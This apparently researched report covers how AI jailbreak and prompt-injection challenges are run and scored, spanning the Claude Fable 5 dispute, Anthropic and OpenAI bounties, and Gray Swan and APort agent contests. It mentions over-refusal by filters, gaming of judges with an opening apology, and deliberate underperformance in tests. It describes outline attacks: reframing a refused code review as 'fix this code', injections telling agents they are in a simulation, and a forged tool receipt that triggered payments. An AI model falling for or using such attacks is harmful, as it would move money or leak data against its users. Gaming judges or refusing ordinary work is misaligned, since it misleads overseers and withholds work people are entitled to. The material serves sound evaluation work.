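Gao also tried to fool the judges without removing any harmful text. Adding one sentence of apology and refusal before an answer changed the general-purpose models' verdicts in 39 to 88 per cent of the cases they had judged correctly. A developer could exploit this by making a chatbot apologise before every answer, which would lower the number of breaks without making anyone safer. The apology almost never changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict. But when Gao used the classifier's weights to search for misleading text to add, it failed to flag 21 of 30 harmful answers.

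People were better judges but still made mistakes. Two annotators checked 80 of the altered answers and disagreed about five, all of which turned out to be harmful. In two of those five, the opening apology had misled the annotator who called the answer harmless.

An organiser can't assume that a judge will make the same errors on new material. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million answers from one small model. The HarmBench classifier called 0.3 per cent of them unsafe (roughly 36,000), while a judge called Granite called 4.4 per cent unsafe (roughly 528,000). The HarmBench classifier had flagged too many answers in Gao's test, but here it flagged far fewer than Granite. The organiser therefore needs people to label a sample of answers from the challenge itself.

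Several models can also vote on whether an attack succeeded. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack only if at least four of five models, each from a different vendor, rated the answer as genuinely harmful. An earlier panel of three worked badly because one member confirmed 99 to 100 per cent of the cases it saw, which left the decision to a single vote. The researchers kept each model's verdict so that others could apply a different rule. Models from different vendors may still make the same mistakes. Requiring four votes also reduces false breaks at the risk of missing real ones.

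### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the lack of an agreed definition of a break contributed to the withdrawal of a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong filters against misuse for hacking, while only selected partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

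The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's filters. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, described the method in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it complied. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

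Officials treated this as a serious bypass. The government said the method gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability (Hindustan Times, *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*). White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Reuters, 2026, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*).

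The officials had some reason to worry. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and a phrase that gets past them on simple code might also work on code where Mythos's skill matters. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But the government did not publish its evidence. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter gave no basis for the restrictions.

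Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said that no tester had found a universal one and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. It argued that a standard of recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone.

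When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The company ran these tests itself and had lost a product over the claim it was testing, although anyone with the report and access to the models could repeat them.

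Whether this was a break depends on the definition. Fable's filters block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Anthropic accepts that the method got some of these requests past the filters. If a break means getting the model to do something its filters are supposed to block, Amazon's researchers found one. If it means giving an attacker abilities he could not get elsewhere, as in the AntiBombGPT rules, they did not, provided Anthropic's tests were sound. Moussouris denies that the filters were bypassed at all, arguing that repairing code is legitimate defensive work. Anthropic had shown her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her.

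The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was consistent with all these positions, because a jailbreak can be serious even if it is narrow. In July, after Anthropic had changed the filters, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on Fable and found no universal jailbreak by its own definition, which supported the claim.

Anthropic trained a new filter to get Fable back into use, and says it blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. If Moussouris is right that the original requests were legitimate, then there was no break to fix, and the filter made over-refusal worse.

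Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity, and proposed scoring four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026, modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, so the companies whose models would be rated also help write the scale. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government a more precise term to debate than "jailbreak", but they would still have needed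 to agree on the score at which a government may take a model away from its users.

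## Recruiting attackers and giving them reason to try

Suppose the engineer has frozen payment policy 1.0, defined a break and found an outside judge. She announces the challenge on the firm's website. After a month, nobody has got the assistant to make a false payment, but only eleven people have opened the page and two have sent an email, one of which was a job inquiry.

If nobody breaks a policy, that means little unless skilled people tried hard to break it. Suppose a capable attacker who spends a week on a flawed policy has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. If one such attacker fails, the director's confidence in the policy rises from 50 to 59 per cent, no more than the engineer's own tests achieved. If ten fail, each with different ideas, it rises to about 97 per cent. Confidence stays at 50 per cent if ten thousand people read the challenge page but never attempt an attack.

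### What keeps a good attacker working

Open entry attracts people the organiser would not have thought to invite. It also attracts many who try one trick and leave, and perhaps a few who want the forbidden answers for themselves. An organiser who vets applicants can check for skill and keep some of those people out, but she may end up choosing attackers who think the way she does.

Paying for every break gives attackers reason to continue after their first success and to report partial ones, but the organiser may pay many times for small variations on one flaw. A single prize for the first full success directs effort at the most serious kind of failure, but it discourages anyone who suspects that a rival is ahead. A tester who thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of winning $25,000 can expect $1,250 on average. If the attempt takes 100 hours, that is $12.50 an hour, and she will probably find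 better-paid work.

Attackers also need time and feedback. The engineer's attackers can tell at once whether an attack worked, because they receive the money if it did. Someone who gets a chatbot to write about a poison may not know whether the answer is detailed enough to count. If the organiser tells him, he can improve his attack, but he also gets information that most criminals wouldn't have.

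### The price of a break

In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by the price at which someone will sell a way to break it. The owner offers a small reward for a new flaw and raises it until somebody reports one. Testers who wait for a higher price risk losing the reward to a rival, so the winning reward should be close to the cost of finding a flaw.

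Suppose the engineer offers a $100 reward, raises it by $100 a week and gets a report of a successful attack at $900. A thief with similar skills could probably also find a way in for about $900. If the firm's account usually holds $40,000, the assistant is too weak to protect it.

If someone sells an attack to a system's owner, the sale shows that someone could break the system for that price, even if the owner set the price. An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret. It suggests that a break costs more than the prize only if capable people heard about the offer, trusted the firm to pay, had enough time and could not make more by selling the attack to someone else or using it themselves. For example, a thief who can take $40,000 from an account has no reason to sell his method for $900.

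An engineer who offers a fixed prize chooses the figure that she will later advertise. If she offers $50 and nobody claims it, she learns only that nobody wanted to do the work for $50. A very large prize can be just as uninformative if its rules exclude the likely attacks, as those of Telegram's first contest did. In Schechter's scheme, the price rises until someone sells a vulnerability, so the engineer cannot stop at a figure that suits her.

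Testers may hold back a flaw they have already found if they expect the reward to rise. OpenAI reduced what testers lost by reporting early when it raised the rewards in its bounty programme for ordinary software flaws. The company applied the new rates to reports still awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

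### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two tests of its constitutional classifiers, one invited and one open. These classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

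*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invitation-only test of a prototype. About 800 people applied, mostly through a public announcement. Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. The team counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

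The attackers had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team explained how the system was built and chose questions that were safe to show to strangers. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. An automated grader passed an answer if it contained at least half as much of the expected harmful detail as answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, attackers could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

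Anthropic paid out $95,000, including small fees for answering a survey about working hours. The team estimated that participants had spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The company advertised "over 3,000 hours", using the low end of its estimate. At 4,720 hours, participants earned about $20 an hour on average, though many earned nothing.

None of the 113 reports counted as answering all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

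One report appeared to answer everything, but the team found that a fault in the deployment software had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a customer would still have received the harmful text. If the organiser freezes and tests the whole system, as the engineer should, a fault like this counts as a break.

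The grader was another weak point. Many of the highest-scoring answers contained the expected terms but too little connected detail for anyone to act on. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. Even the partial successes may therefore overstate how much dangerous help people got. However, attackers were paid in full for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

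The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Any filter that refuses so many requests will stop many attacks, but Anthropic could not have sold this one.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then retrained the filters, and by its own measurements the new version refused ordinary conversations only 0.38 percentage points more often than the unprotected model. Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration system from 3 to 10 February 2025, as its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes. This time attackers had to pass eight questions, all about chemical weapons, one after another.

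The demonstration opened without prizes. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. Participants could check their answers with an automated grader as they went, instead of waiting for one round of feedback on a report. The company did not change the classifiers during the week.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed parts of an answer as input and changes for several questions. The other two answered every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added awards for the other two entrants, for a total of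 $55,000.

If Anthropic had closed the demonstration on Friday evening, it could have truthfully announced that five days of public attack had produced no universal jailbreak. Within a few more days, attackers had found one. The late successes came after the prize announcement, but by then attackers had also had several days to learn how the filters behaved, so the timing does not show how much the money mattered.

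The contrast with the invited bounty doesn't prove that open entry works better, because Anthropic also changed the filters, topic, number of questions, prizes and feedback along with the entry rules. A fair comparison would give invited and uninvited attackers the same frozen system on the same terms.

The demonstration suggests that an open challenge attracts far fewer serious attackers than its user count implies. The site had 13,960 users, who held more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. Only 339 of them passed the first question. Those users accounted for more than 300,000 of the chats and about 3,700 of the hours, and Anthropic used these lower figures to describe the effort. Counting only those users excludes casual visitors, but it also excludes any skilled attacker who tried hard and failed the first question.

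The automated grader caused trouble here too, refusing to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. Most users tried again. The company also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because a grading error there could have denied them a prize.

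### The successor's tests

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report bounties on four later versions. They again asked attackers to answer eight questions and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
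|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

For the last two versions, the team raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that answered only a few questions. It also paid a bonus for answers with at least three quarters of the detail of an unprotected model's answers, which gave attackers a reason to continue past the halfway mark. The team gave attackers four retired questions with their marking schemes to practise on, and replaced those questions in the test with four new ones.

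Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The final version refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic during a month-long trial, so it did not get this result by refusing everything, as the prototype might have.

A footnote about the previous version makes that last result less reassuring. The bounty on that version also produced no universal jailbreak, in almost three times as many attempts. But expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants either lacked the experts' skill and tools or had too little reason to use them. The same could be true of the participants in the final version's bounty.

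The low count of high-risk vulnerabilities is also weak evidence that the final version is more robust than the previous one. If it were only as robust, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The final version is much cheaper to run, so a company might prefer it even if the two are equally robust.

### OpenAI's private and public challenges

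OpenAI has tested its defences against biological misuse mainly through private bounties. From July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted specialists to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of the challenge's questions. It offered the same sum for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5 that September.

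OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five and accepted attacks only through the Codex desktop application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

OpenAI may have raised the reward to attract more applicants, or because it had become more worried about what a break would allow, so the increase does not show that the newer models are twice as hard to break. By November 2026, it was offering up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary software. Someone who could do both kinds of work might reasonably choose to look for software flaws instead.

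Unlike a short contest, a permanent programme lets an attacker spend three months on an attack if he needs to. But OpenAI chooses who takes part and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the earlier rounds explicitly covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. A participant who won could not announce it, and one who thought the judges had wrongly rejected his attack could not show it to anyone else. Outsiders therefore cannot treat the lack of a reported winner as evidence that nobody won.

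OpenAI has good reason to keep secret a working method for extracting biological weapons information, at least until it has fixed the problem. It does not need to be as secretive about how many people took part, how many hours they worked or whether anyone won. Anthropic published those figures and named its winners.

OpenAI was more open with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. In August 2025, it launched a public contest with $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, explains that entrants had to find new vulnerabilities. OpenAI suggested areas such as deception, misuse of tools and deliberately poor performance in tests, but set no fixed list of forbidden questions.

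OpenAI's contest was a search for unknown problems, so it could not produce a simple pass. Weedon welcomes the invitation to outsiders but objects that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. If a contest doesn't reward reports of known flaws, it can end without anyone reporting how many of them can still be exploited. She also wants OpenAI to explain how its findings would affect later decisions.

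Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that entrants sent in more than 600 submissions, and that fifteen teams, drawn from the prize winners and honourable mentions, showed their work at a closing event. He was one of the presenters there. The contest evidently attracted serious effort, but a submission is not necessarily a successful attack, and the total is little evidence of how hard any particular defence is to defeat.

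### Permission to attack

People who tested the Kaggle models could run them on their own computers. But anyone who tests a commercial chatbot without an invitation risks losing their account, because companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and they may also fear a lawsuit. The payment challenge has the same problem, since an email that tricks a firm into sending money looks like fraud. The engineer should state in writing which attacks the firm permits and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

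Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies should offer this protection all the time, not only during contests. They proposed a legal safe harbour, under which a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. They considered the companies' own access programmes a poor substitute because these admit too few kinds of people and are not independent of the company being tested.

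A promise of safe harbour matters most to people whose results the company would not welcome. A company can refuse to invite a hostile critic to its bounty, but with a safe harbour the critic could still test the product and publish the result after giving the company time to respond.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because a company that sees someone ask forty questions about nerve agents cannot easily tell whether that person is a researcher or a poisoner, and a poisoner could claim to be doing research. If the company waits until it is certain before suspending anyone, it gives up a useful defence. Vetting applicants in advance helps, and Anthropic assessed their ethics as well as their skill.

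Invited participants can misuse access too. Cunningham and colleagues at first gave attackers credits, then switched to giving them access to a single test model, partly to prevent misuse of the platform. When counting attempts, they left out users if the filters had refused 5 per cent or less of their queries, since they might have joined for reasons other than attacking.

A safe harbour could take account of these concerns by protecting only testers who register, stay within a stated limit and report what they find. But if the company alone decides who may register, the programme is still invitation-only. An outside body could approve researchers instead, and the company could keep the right to stop anyone who seems to be trying to cause real harm.

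### When attackers use AI

Hours and attempts are useful measures of effort only while people do most of the attacking. To estimate hours, Cunningham and colleagues divided the usage logs into five-minute blocks and counted each block in which a user sent a query. With this method, a program left running overnight can add eight hours to the total. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in the first bounty by leaving out queries that arrived faster than a person could plausibly send them. Their estimate changed by less than 150 hours, so automation probably did not inflate it much. Organisers will need to repeat the check as attackers automate more of their work.

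Companies already use AI to attack their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models, including GPT-Red, that write jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some can read the target's replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports how often the target withstands a given number of attempts, and counts it as a failure if even one attempt gets harmful help. This measure suits attackers who can easily try again.

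In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent before. This is a large improvement, but a 0.21 per cent success rate still matters when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are harder than others and a program may repeat the same idea.

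OpenAI also used automated attackers to train Astra, so a good score could partly reflect its training against those attackers. OpenAI therefore included attackers in its jailbreak tests that it had kept out of training. These tests are adaptive and far more thorough than a fixed list of attacks, but they are still self-written evaluations.

Human attackers are still needed. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, human attackers together did better than an automated search. The experts who defeated Anthropic's two-stage filter combined their own skill with automated tools. Some OpenAI engineers use its models to find software flaws, yet the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its bug bounty ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. It also plans a testing sprint in which outside researchers will use AI, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug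 Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

An hour of human work adds almost nothing to the evidence if it goes into variations that a program could produce in a minute, but an approach that no program has tried may be worth more than a million automated attempts. An organiser can encourage new approaches by running the best available automated attackers before the challenge opens, publishing the results and paying people for attacks that the programs missed.

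Cheaper attack methods also lower the price of breaking an unchanged system. Suppose an expert needed 100 hours at $50 an hour to get past the engineer's check last year, and a program can now do it overnight for $200. By Schechter's measure, the assistant's strength has fallen from $5,000 to $200. If the engineer advertises an unclaimed $1,000 prize, she should therefore give the date and say which automated tools the attackers had.

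## Turning attacks into a number

When the challenge closes, the engineer has a log of several hundred emails and a few false payments, and the director wants one figure. The engineer can divide the number of false payments by the number of emails, senders or people who got paid. All three figures can be accurate, but in a large challenge the highest success rate can be almost thirty times the lowest.

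### One competition, several success rates

In March 2025, Gray Swan opened a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 language models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk with access to a hundred patients' records, and attackers had to get it to show them someone else's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded.

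Attackers got each of the 22 models to perform all 44 forbidden behaviours, one for each job, so the success rate counted by behaviour is 100 per cent. This rate and the much lower rate per attempt are both correct because attackers could try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

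The scoring rules also affected the rate per attempt. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a person could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so entrants had good reason to keep trying until they succeeded and then move on. They had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the challenge ended. Programs and panels of language models judged the submissions, and entrants who disagreed could eventually appeal to a person at the institute.

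The prizes totalled $171,800. The organisers set aside $86,000 for the people with the most breaks and $45,000 to divide among breaks. The rest went to the first people to break a model on all of a week's behaviours, to newcomers, and to people who reported over-refusals.

Under these rules, the rate is easier to understand as about 29 attempts per break. In Gray Swan's (2025) totals for each model, attackers succeeded in 1.47 per cent of chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, or about one in 68, and 6.49 per cent of chats with Llama 3.3 70B, or about one in 15. Breaking Claude took more than four times as many attempts, which is useful to a firm choosing between the two models. But it would be wrong to call Claude 98.5 per cent secure, because attackers got it to do everything on the list.

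The organisers warn that adding OpenAI's o3 near the end of the challenge may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because attackers already knew what worked on other models.

The best attackers did far better than 3.4 per cent. Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, about 95 per cent of the maximum of 968 (44 behaviours on 22 models). Because 924 is exactly 44 times 21, they had probably broken every behaviour on every model except one of the two that were added late.

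*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, although no model in Gray Swan's totals exceeds 6.49 per cent. The paper divides breaks by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts, so the 12.7 per cent is not directly comparable with another competition's rate per attempt. The paper's rate was 27.1 per cent when attackers planted instructions in material the agent read, and 5.7 per cent when they typed to it directly.

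The numerator is also uncertain, because some attacks fooled the automated judges. In one scenario, an agent was not allowed to speak French, and an entrant scored by getting it to repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times.

### A test made of successful attacks

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of behaviour and model, and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours, depending on the model. Within ten attacks per behaviour, most models had failed on nearly all of the behaviours.

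This result applies to an attacker who starts with a collection of attacks that have already worked for other people. That is a realistic threat, because people share attacks that work. But the collection excludes the 97 per cent of attempts that failed, so the result does not show how often a new idea succeeds. Many of the 19 models had also been targets in the competition, so some of the attacks had already worked on them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been targets, and this is better evidence that attacks carry over from one model to another.

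### Chats, submissions and copies

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that kept its units of measurement separate. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by planting instructions in emails, web pages and code that 13 models read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

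Participants could try an attack and read the reply before deciding whether to have it judged. Dziemian and colleagues call each try a chat and each request for a verdict a submission. Removing duplicates, meaning identical attacks on the same model and behaviour, left 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks.

The success rate is therefore 3.2 per cent per chat or 12.8 per cent per submission. People could choose not to submit attacks that had obviously failed, so the rate per submission depends on how selective they were as well as how robust the models were. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per chat, which ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

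| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Breaks per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Breaks per attempt on the most robust model | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Breaks per attempt on the least robust model | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Behaviours broken on the most robust model | 44 of 44 | 13 of 37 |
| Models broken at least once | 22 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

The overall rates per attempt are almost the same, but this does not mean that models had stopped improving, because the two competitions used different models and tasks. The later one also defined a break more strictly, and its organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models.

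Attackers broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 behaviours, which is best treated as a minimum because they might well have broken it on more with more attempts. Breaks on every model were still accumulating at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, and attackers made only about 12,000 attempts on Opus, compared with an average of about 80,000 per model in the 2025 competition. The apparent improvement on 2025 may therefore partly reflect the smaller number of attempts.

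Removing identical attacks does not remove repeated ideas, because an attack with one changed word counts as new. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks, all written by one person, that used almost the same wording to tell the agent it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. These attacks covered 21 behaviours and nine models.

Chance also affects the count. The researchers ran each attack once. When they later reran a selection of the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

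### How to read zero breaks

After the engineer patched her permission check, attackers sent 200 emails to version 1.1 and none succeeded. The observed success rate is 0 per cent, but the true rate could be higher. If one email in a thousand worked, all 200 would still fail about 82 per cent of the time.

To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, suppose that every email has the same chance *r* of success and that the results are independent. The chance of no breaks in *n* emails is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The exact 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

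upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 200 emails, the bound is 1.49 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, 200 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less work. It divides 3 by the number of independent trials, so 200 emails give a bound of 1.5 per cent. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the engineer's original forty emails, it gives 7.5 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent from the exact formula.

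Both methods fail if the trials are not independent. Suppose ten people sent the 200 emails, and each tried one idea in twenty wordings. If an idea was never going to work, all twenty emails would fail together. The engineer then has closer to ten trials than 200, and the exact upper bound rises from 1.5 to 26 per cent.

The 26 per cent is a limit on the share of such people who would get a false payment, while the 1.5 per cent was a limit on the share of emails. Real attackers usually have more than one idea, so the evidence counts for more than ten trials but less than 200. Statisticians call this problem clustering, and the cautious solution is to count people, not emails.

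Clustering matters even when there are plenty of breaks. In the later Gray Swan competition, about 50 of the 464 participants accounted for 88 per cent of the activity. For agents that used tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow seems to have been calculated as if every chat were independent, and a different 50 people could easily have produced a rate outside it.

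### APort's unclaimed prize

APort Technologies makes a check that sits between a language model and its tools, much like the engineer's permission check. In March 2026, APort invited the public to talk a simulated bank's agent into transferring money. The contest had five levels, each with its own policy. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reported that month that none of the 879 attempts at the top level had succeeded, leaving its $5,000 prize unclaimed. At the lowest level, 74.6 per cent of attempts had succeeded.

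By the rule of three, 879 failed attacks would give an upper bound of 0.34 per cent on the attack success rate. But the top level's policy gave the agent no permission to make payments and set its spending limit at $0. Unless the software had a fault, the check would refuse every transfer, whatever an attacker persuaded the model to do. Attackers had not seen the policy, so they could not have known this. The engineer could get the same result by disconnecting the assistant from the bank.

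At the lowest level, the policy allowed payments to anyone, so a "successful" attack there was a payment that the policy permitted. The fall from 74.6 to 0 per cent therefore compares a policy that allowed almost everything with one that allowed nothing, and neither rate measures how hard it is to get past the check.

Six months later, Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, called the top level's zero "structural rather than empirical" and acknowledged that it did not show how hard the attackers' task was. He also left that level out of his main results. When he replayed its attacks without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 replays ended in a payment. But the instructions at that level told the model to use the payment tool, so the payments were not evidence of clever attacks.

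### Zero failures in 69,297 replays

In a more informative test, described in the September paper, Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. Level 2 allowed payments to three recipients, as the payment assistant's policy does, and levels 3 and 4 each allowed payments to one. A payment to anyone else counted as a failure.

Without the check, there were 140 failures in 76,842 replays, or 0.18 per cent. Of the 790 sessions in which participants had written the attacks, 24 (3 per cent) contained an attack that worked on at least one model. One session produced 67 of the failures, and ten sessions produced 90 per cent.

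Of the 140 failures, 111 also came from one trick. The attacker's messages included a forged receipt, which made it look as if the agent's own tool had already verified the recipient. The model treated the receipt as real and sent the money. The 140 failures may therefore represent only a handful of separate discoveries.

With the check, there were no failures in 69,297 replays. The agent still paid permitted recipients in 25,370 of them, so the check was not simply blocking every payment. Uchibeke gives upper bounds of 0.0043 per cent per replay and 0.38 per cent per session (3 divided by 790). He prefers the per-session bound because attacks from the same session are not independent.

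The session bound is almost ninety times higher and is the better of the two. It may still be too low if some participants opened several sessions. The table adds two more ways of counting the same result of zero, with bounds from the rule of three.

| Unit | Number of units | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 69,297 | 0.0043% |
| Attack texts | 2,809 | 0.11% |
| Sessions | 790 | 0.38% |
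| Payment requests refused for a forbidden recipient | 148 | 2.0% |

The last row matters because most replays never tested the rule about recipients. In many, the model did not try to pay anyone, and in most of the others it tried to pay someone on the list. The check blocked 187 of 25,640 payment requests, including 148 because of the recipient.

Even 2 per cent is not a very meaningful bound, because the check compares the recipient with a list and gives the same answer every time. Uchibeke's scoring program compared the recipient of each completed payment with the same list, so a failure could appear only if the check had a bug or something bypassed it. The engineer's first forty emails had a similar weakness, since her check and her definition of a failure both depended only on the name.

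The result is good evidence that APort's software worked as its author designed it to, but much weaker evidence that the policy protected the bank. All 25,370 replays with a payment were of attacks, and Uchibeke did not judge whether the payments were legitimate. If an attacker had found the equivalent of the landlord trick, a payment that passes the check but should never have happened, the score would still have been zero.

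Uchibeke also did not have a complete set of multi-message replays with the check on for three of the models. Of the 140 failures without the check, 105 came from combinations of model, attack and replay method that he had also completed with the check on. The check would probably have stopped the other 35 payments too, but he did not test them.

### What Uchibeke disclosed

Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the tests himself. Both papers disclose that he founded APort, and the September paper calls his role a conflict of interest. He released the replay results, the scoring code and the plan he filed beforehand, so other people can recompute most of his figures.

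He also disclosed that he had tested a local copy of the check, which at level 4 required a code in the payment's reference that APort's published policy does not enforce. He knew of this difference, yet found no mismatch when he compared the copy with APort's hosted version on 100 cases. By the rule of three, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The extra requirement probably changed little, since the check refused only nine requests for lack of a code. Even so, Uchibeke accepts that the level 4 result is not by itself evidence about the published policy.

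Two language models judged the records as a second check on the scoring. Uchibeke measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.772 overall, but only 0.521 at level 5 and 0.167 at level 3. Kappa tends to be low when almost every case has the same answer. At level 3, models without the check asked for a payment in only 13 of 15,969 replays, so the 0.167 may understate the judges' reliability.

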